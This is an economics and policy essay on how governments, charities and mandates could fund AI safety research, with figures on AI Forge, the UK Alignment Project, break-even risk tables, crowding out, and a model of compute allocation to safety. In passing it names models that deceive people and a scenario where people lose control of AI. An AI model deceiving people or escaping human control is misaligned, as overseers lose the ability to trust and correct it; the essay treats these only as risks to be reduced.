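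A prize pays only for success. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, gave $8.5 million to the three teams whose AI systems were best at finding and repairing software flaws. Prizes need a goal that judges can score, and it is easier to score the repair of software flaws than progress in understanding why a model deceives people.

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if someone builds it to an agreed standard. The hypothetical chipmaker in the security example needed three buyers to break even on a secure chip. If two developers ordered and the government promised to be the third, the chipmaker could go ahead. Taxpayers would pay nothing if the chip failed to meet the standard.

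The fellowship would support doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers and hire other researchers for fixed terms to run the fast grants. Kraprayoon puts the cost at about $40 million a year, including the grants, and suggests a pilot of $5 million to $10 million.

The memo also says agencies could start by moving 5% to 10% of their existing AI research funds into this work. CSIS puts non-defence spending at $3.3 billion, so that would be $165 million to $330 million a year. But the money would come out of other public research, which Clancy estimates has a social return of 140% to 210%. Moving it would therefore be worthwhile only if safety research had a higher return.

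### What governments fund in late 2026

In June 2026 DARPA and NSF launched AI Forge, which closely resembles the memo's consortium. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) gives much the same justification, that many problems important to national security "lack immediate commercial applications". Universities will lead the projects, and companies will supply models, computing power and expertise. The research covers interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to deliberate attack. The organisers drew the research problems partly from a January workshop with eight frontier companies (DARPA, 2026). They will revise the problems every six months.

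Each project will receive $750,000 to $3 million for up to a year, according to Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026). DARPA announced no total at the launch, but one project for each of the 15 research challenges would cost $11 million to $45 million. Participants are expected to share the results, preferably as open source, according to EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*. Open-source release would spread the benefits further than the memo's shared rights, because developers outside the group could use the work.

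None of the three research areas specifically covers protecting model weights from theft or interactions between agents from different companies, so AI Forge mostly addresses the first of Kraprayoon's three gaps. Individual projects may touch on the others.

Congress has done less. Senator Maggie Hassan introduced the Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act in December 2025. PolicySoup's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* lists it as bipartisan but still in committee.

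The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main body for testing frontier models, and developers work with it voluntarily. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, received up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024. A 2026 bill would write the centre into law, give it shared facilities for testing AI and set up federal prize contests, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The testing would remain voluntary.

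Britain's AI Security Institute combines public and private money in a single fund, the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with £15 million. The total reached £27 million in February 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft joined Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic as partners. Rival developers will evidently contribute to shared research when a government organises it, though nobody outside the companies knows whether they cut their own budgets in response.

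| Programme | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forge (US) | $750,000 to $3m per project | Launched June 2026 |
| Alignment Project (UK and partners) | £27m | Funding research |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59m over several years | Funding research |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m over five years | Launched November 2024 |
| Frontier Science Fellowship (US) | About $40m a year | Proposed in Kraprayoon's memo |
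| Safety-critical AI research (US) | $1.5bn over five years | Proposed by New Lines Institute |

The last proposal is by far the largest. New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the money to fund systems that combine machine learning with explicit logical rules, because it thinks machine learning alone is too unreliable for uses where mistakes can be fatal. A government that funded this one approach could spend $300 million a year and still learn little about the models companies sell.

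### Charities and AI fortunes

Charities funded much of the early independent work on AI safety. A forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025), puts global spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.) Using Jones's estimates, the post concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times that total.

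The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the $100 million almost certainly leaves out some of the safety work companies do themselves. A developer that spends $5 billion a year on research compute and gives 6% of it to safety would spend $300 million on that alone. Jones's figure also covers any way of reducing the risk, including slower development, whereas the $100 million is mostly for research and related work.

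Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, considers charitable funding too limited in size and scope to correct the market failure. This may change, because AI has made some donors extremely rich. If the public benefit fund that holds about $50 billion of Anthropic's stock paid out 5% a year and a tenth of that went to safety research, that would provide $250 million a year. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has promised $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against AI's dangers.

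Donations of this kind rise and fall with AI share prices. That is partly an advantage, since the money grows as the technology becomes more powerful. But a crash in AI shares could end a research programme halfway through, even if the models remained as dangerous. Donors whose wealth depends on a developer may also hesitate to fund research that would hurt its sales.

The same few donors also pay for much of the policy research on whether AI safety needs more money. Coefficient Giving's main backer is Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic. A July 2026 paper from RAND's centre on the geopolitics of AGI lists Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures among its funders. RAND says that donors have no influence on its findings.

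### What $10 billion would have to achieve

Nobody can say how much a national research programme would reduce the danger from AI. Break-even analysis instead calculates how much the programme would have to reduce the danger to repay its cost, and readers can then judge whether that is likely. RAND researchers applied this method in March 2026. According to the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), they asked whether "a major national investment" in research on trustworthy AI could be justified under various plausible assumptions about risks, benefits and costs.

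The arithmetic is simple for a programme that costs $10 billion. If a disaster has probability *p* and would do damage *L*, and the programme cuts the probability by a fraction *r*, then the programme pays when

*p* × *L* × *r* > $10 billion.

The last row of the table uses Jones's $10 million a life for a disaster that kills all 340 million Americans.

| Chance of disaster without the programme | Damage | Expected loss | Cut in the risk needed to break even |
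|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100bn | $1bn | Impossible |
| 1% | $1tn | $10bn | 100% |
| 10% | $1tn | $100bn | 10% |
| 1% | $3,400tn | $34tn | 0.03% |

People who take the risk of extinction from AI seriously will find almost any competent safety research programme worthwhile, but those who expect only occasional $100 billion accidents will reject it. Even if it prevented no disasters, the programme could pay for itself by making AI more reliable. If that raised US output by 0.035% for a single year, the gain would be about $10 billion.

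However, a low threshold doesn't show that the research would work, or that it would do at least as much good as spending $10 billion on safer data centres or slower development. It also doesn't account for what companies would have done without the programme, and they may respond to public money by spending less of their own.

### Whether grants replace private research

Crowding out, where public spending displaces private spending, wastes less than the drop in private research suggests. Suppose the government spends $10 billion on research and companies respond by cutting $5 billion of similar work. Research grows by only $5 billion, but companies have $5 billion to use elsewhere. Society loses mainly through the taxes, which discourage some work and investment. The table is based on the assumptions that this loss is 25 cents for each dollar raised and that the money companies save is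 worth as much in its new use.

| Private research displaced ($bn) | Additional research ($bn) | Cost to society, including taxes ($bn) | Cost per dollar of additional research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12.5 | $1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.5 | $1.50 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.5 | $3.50 |

If companies cut their own research by half of what the government spends, the programme is still worthwhile as long as each additional dollar of research brings more than $1.50 of benefit. If the cut equals 90% of government spending, the programme mostly moves money from taxpayers to companies.

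The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most public medical research in the United States, has increased patents "without crowding out private investment". Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat published the main study on this question in 2019. They used quirks in NIH's rules that give some research areas more money for reasons unrelated to their promise. Another $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.7 more patents at drug and biotechnology companies. The study counted patents rather than private spending, so companies may have cut some research and still patented more.

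Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen found that when governments in rich countries increased their funding of company research by 10%, often for military reasons, privately funded research rose by 5% to 6%. But Scott Wallsten found in a 2000 study of an American grant programme for small businesses that each dollar of grants displaced about a dollar of the firms' own spending, apparently because the agencies had picked projects that the firms would have pursued anyway.

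Wallsten's result suggests that public money for the memo's consortium, which offers companies help with deployment, could replace money the companies would have spent themselves. Crowding out should be much less of a problem for research that companies have little reason to fund, because they have little spending to cut. If Kraprayoon is right about the three gaps, public money is unlikely to displace much private money there. It is also less likely than NIH grants to attract private money. A drug company can turn a biological discovery into a product, but a developer may have nothing to sell after learning that its model helps terrorists.

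Public money can also displace private research by bidding up pay. Austan Goolsbee calculated in 1998 that much of any increase in government research spending goes into higher salaries for scientists, because their number grows slowly. Ignoring this, he found, can make a programme look 30% to 50% more effective than it is. The problem could be worse in AI, where companies compete fiercely for a few experienced people. Fellowships that train new researchers address it better than larger grants for existing ones, though they take years to work.

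In *The Composition of Federal R&D Spending and U.S. Productivity Growth*, Sytsma and Scott (2026) find that basic research brings larger productivity gains than any other type of federal research spending. This supports Arrow's view that private markets under-invest most in basic research. However, much of the work AI safety needs, such as testing models and securing data centres, is applied.

### Slow agencies, faster models and politics

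Kraprayoon acknowledges that traditional procedures could leave federal efforts "perpetually behind the curve" and proposes flexible contracting and quick grants to prevent this. One of the memo's examples, the Covid-19 Fast Grants, aimed to answer scientists within 48 hours, but private donors paid for it and it operated outside the federal bureaucracy. AI Forge's one-year projects and revisions every six months suggest that agencies can work faster than usual, but a year-long project will probably finish after its participants have released a newer model than the one it studied.

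Another objection is that safety research can speed up the development of dangerous abilities. AI Forge is not designed to avoid this. At its launch, NSF official Erwin Gianchandani said it "will propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security. A model that resists manipulation and stays within its instructions is safer but also more useful to an army. Public money that produces both effects may still reduce risk overall, but its supporters can't count all of it as safety spending.

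Public priorities also change with governments. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and shifted its attention toward national security and competitiveness. The administration also proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half for the 2026 fiscal year, though Congress rejected most of the cut. Researchers who build their careers around federal grants have to plan for such swings. AI Forge's military purpose may protect its budget, but it also steers the research toward the problems of soldiers and intelligence officers, which may not be the ones that matter most to the public.

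A dedicated revenue source, such as the tax on AI chips that Jones has suggested, could make funding more stable. If buyers spent $400 billion a year on these chips, a 1% tax would raise up to $4 billion, far more than the budget of any current programme. Developers would bear much of the cost in proportion to the computing power they use. A future government could still spend the revenue on something else.

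### Making developers do the research

A government could require developers to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety, instead of taxing them and paying universities. The sums would be much larger. If a developer uses $20 billion of compute a year, 10% of it is worth $2 billion, or more than 650 AI Forge grants of the maximum size. The developer's researchers could also work on the newest models.

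*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models such a rule for one developer. At first the developer gives 50% of its compute to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its models take 18 months to go from automating programming to outperforming top experts, and people may permanently lose control of AI during that time. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers this risk for the rest of the period.

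In Gan's formula, knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to

½ + ½√(*s* / 5%),

where *s* is the share of compute for safety. Half of the original learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns. Raising *s* to 14.8% and taking the difference from customers makes knowledge accumulate 36% faster. Customers then keep 35.2% of the compute. Over the 18 months they lose services worth about two months of normal use, but each new model arrives on time.

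Safety work reduces risk more if the developer does more of it early, when the knowledge can protect against more of the later danger. For the same loss to customers, this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. In both cases the cumulative hazard, or total danger over the period, falls by about half.

These figures rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, which puts the risk at 40% if developers have to make a documented case that their models are safe. Gan treated the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start and used it to set how productive safety research is. Gan also assumed the starting shares of compute and the form of the learning formula. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), acknowledges that nobody has measured how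 much safety research reduces this kind of danger.

The result depends heavily on how productive safety research is. With a constant safety share of 14.8%, the danger in the last month is 43% lower than with a 5% share. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the danger would be only 24% lower. If the research taught nothing useful about controlling AI, customers would give up the services for no benefit.

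Gan's other main result is about whether to take the compute from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research gives safety work more time but postpones better models, while taking it from customers causes no delay. If customers would get more than 63.5% of the compute once the 18 months are over, taking it from them is the smaller loss. Otherwise, slowing the research is. A developer that already puts most of its compute into research also loses less by slowing down. Anthropic's 2026 accounts suggest that at least 73% of its compute spending goes on things other than paying customers, and Gan calculates that for such a company, taking compute from capability research is the smaller loss.

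The model represents rival developers only through a 12-month limit on delay. It also assumes that a regulator can see how the developer uses its compute and enforce the rule. In practice, a developer could relabel capability research as safety work, or meet the requirement with safety research it would have done anyway. The second response is another form of crowding out, and it is more likely under a mandate than under a well-chosen grant because the developer picks the projects. The AI Futures Project's requirement to publish the results would help with both problems.

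A compute requirement also can't get a supplier to provide a secure chip, or get several companies' agents to keep compatible records. The chip needs an advance order and the records need a common standard, and a government might spend fairly little on these.
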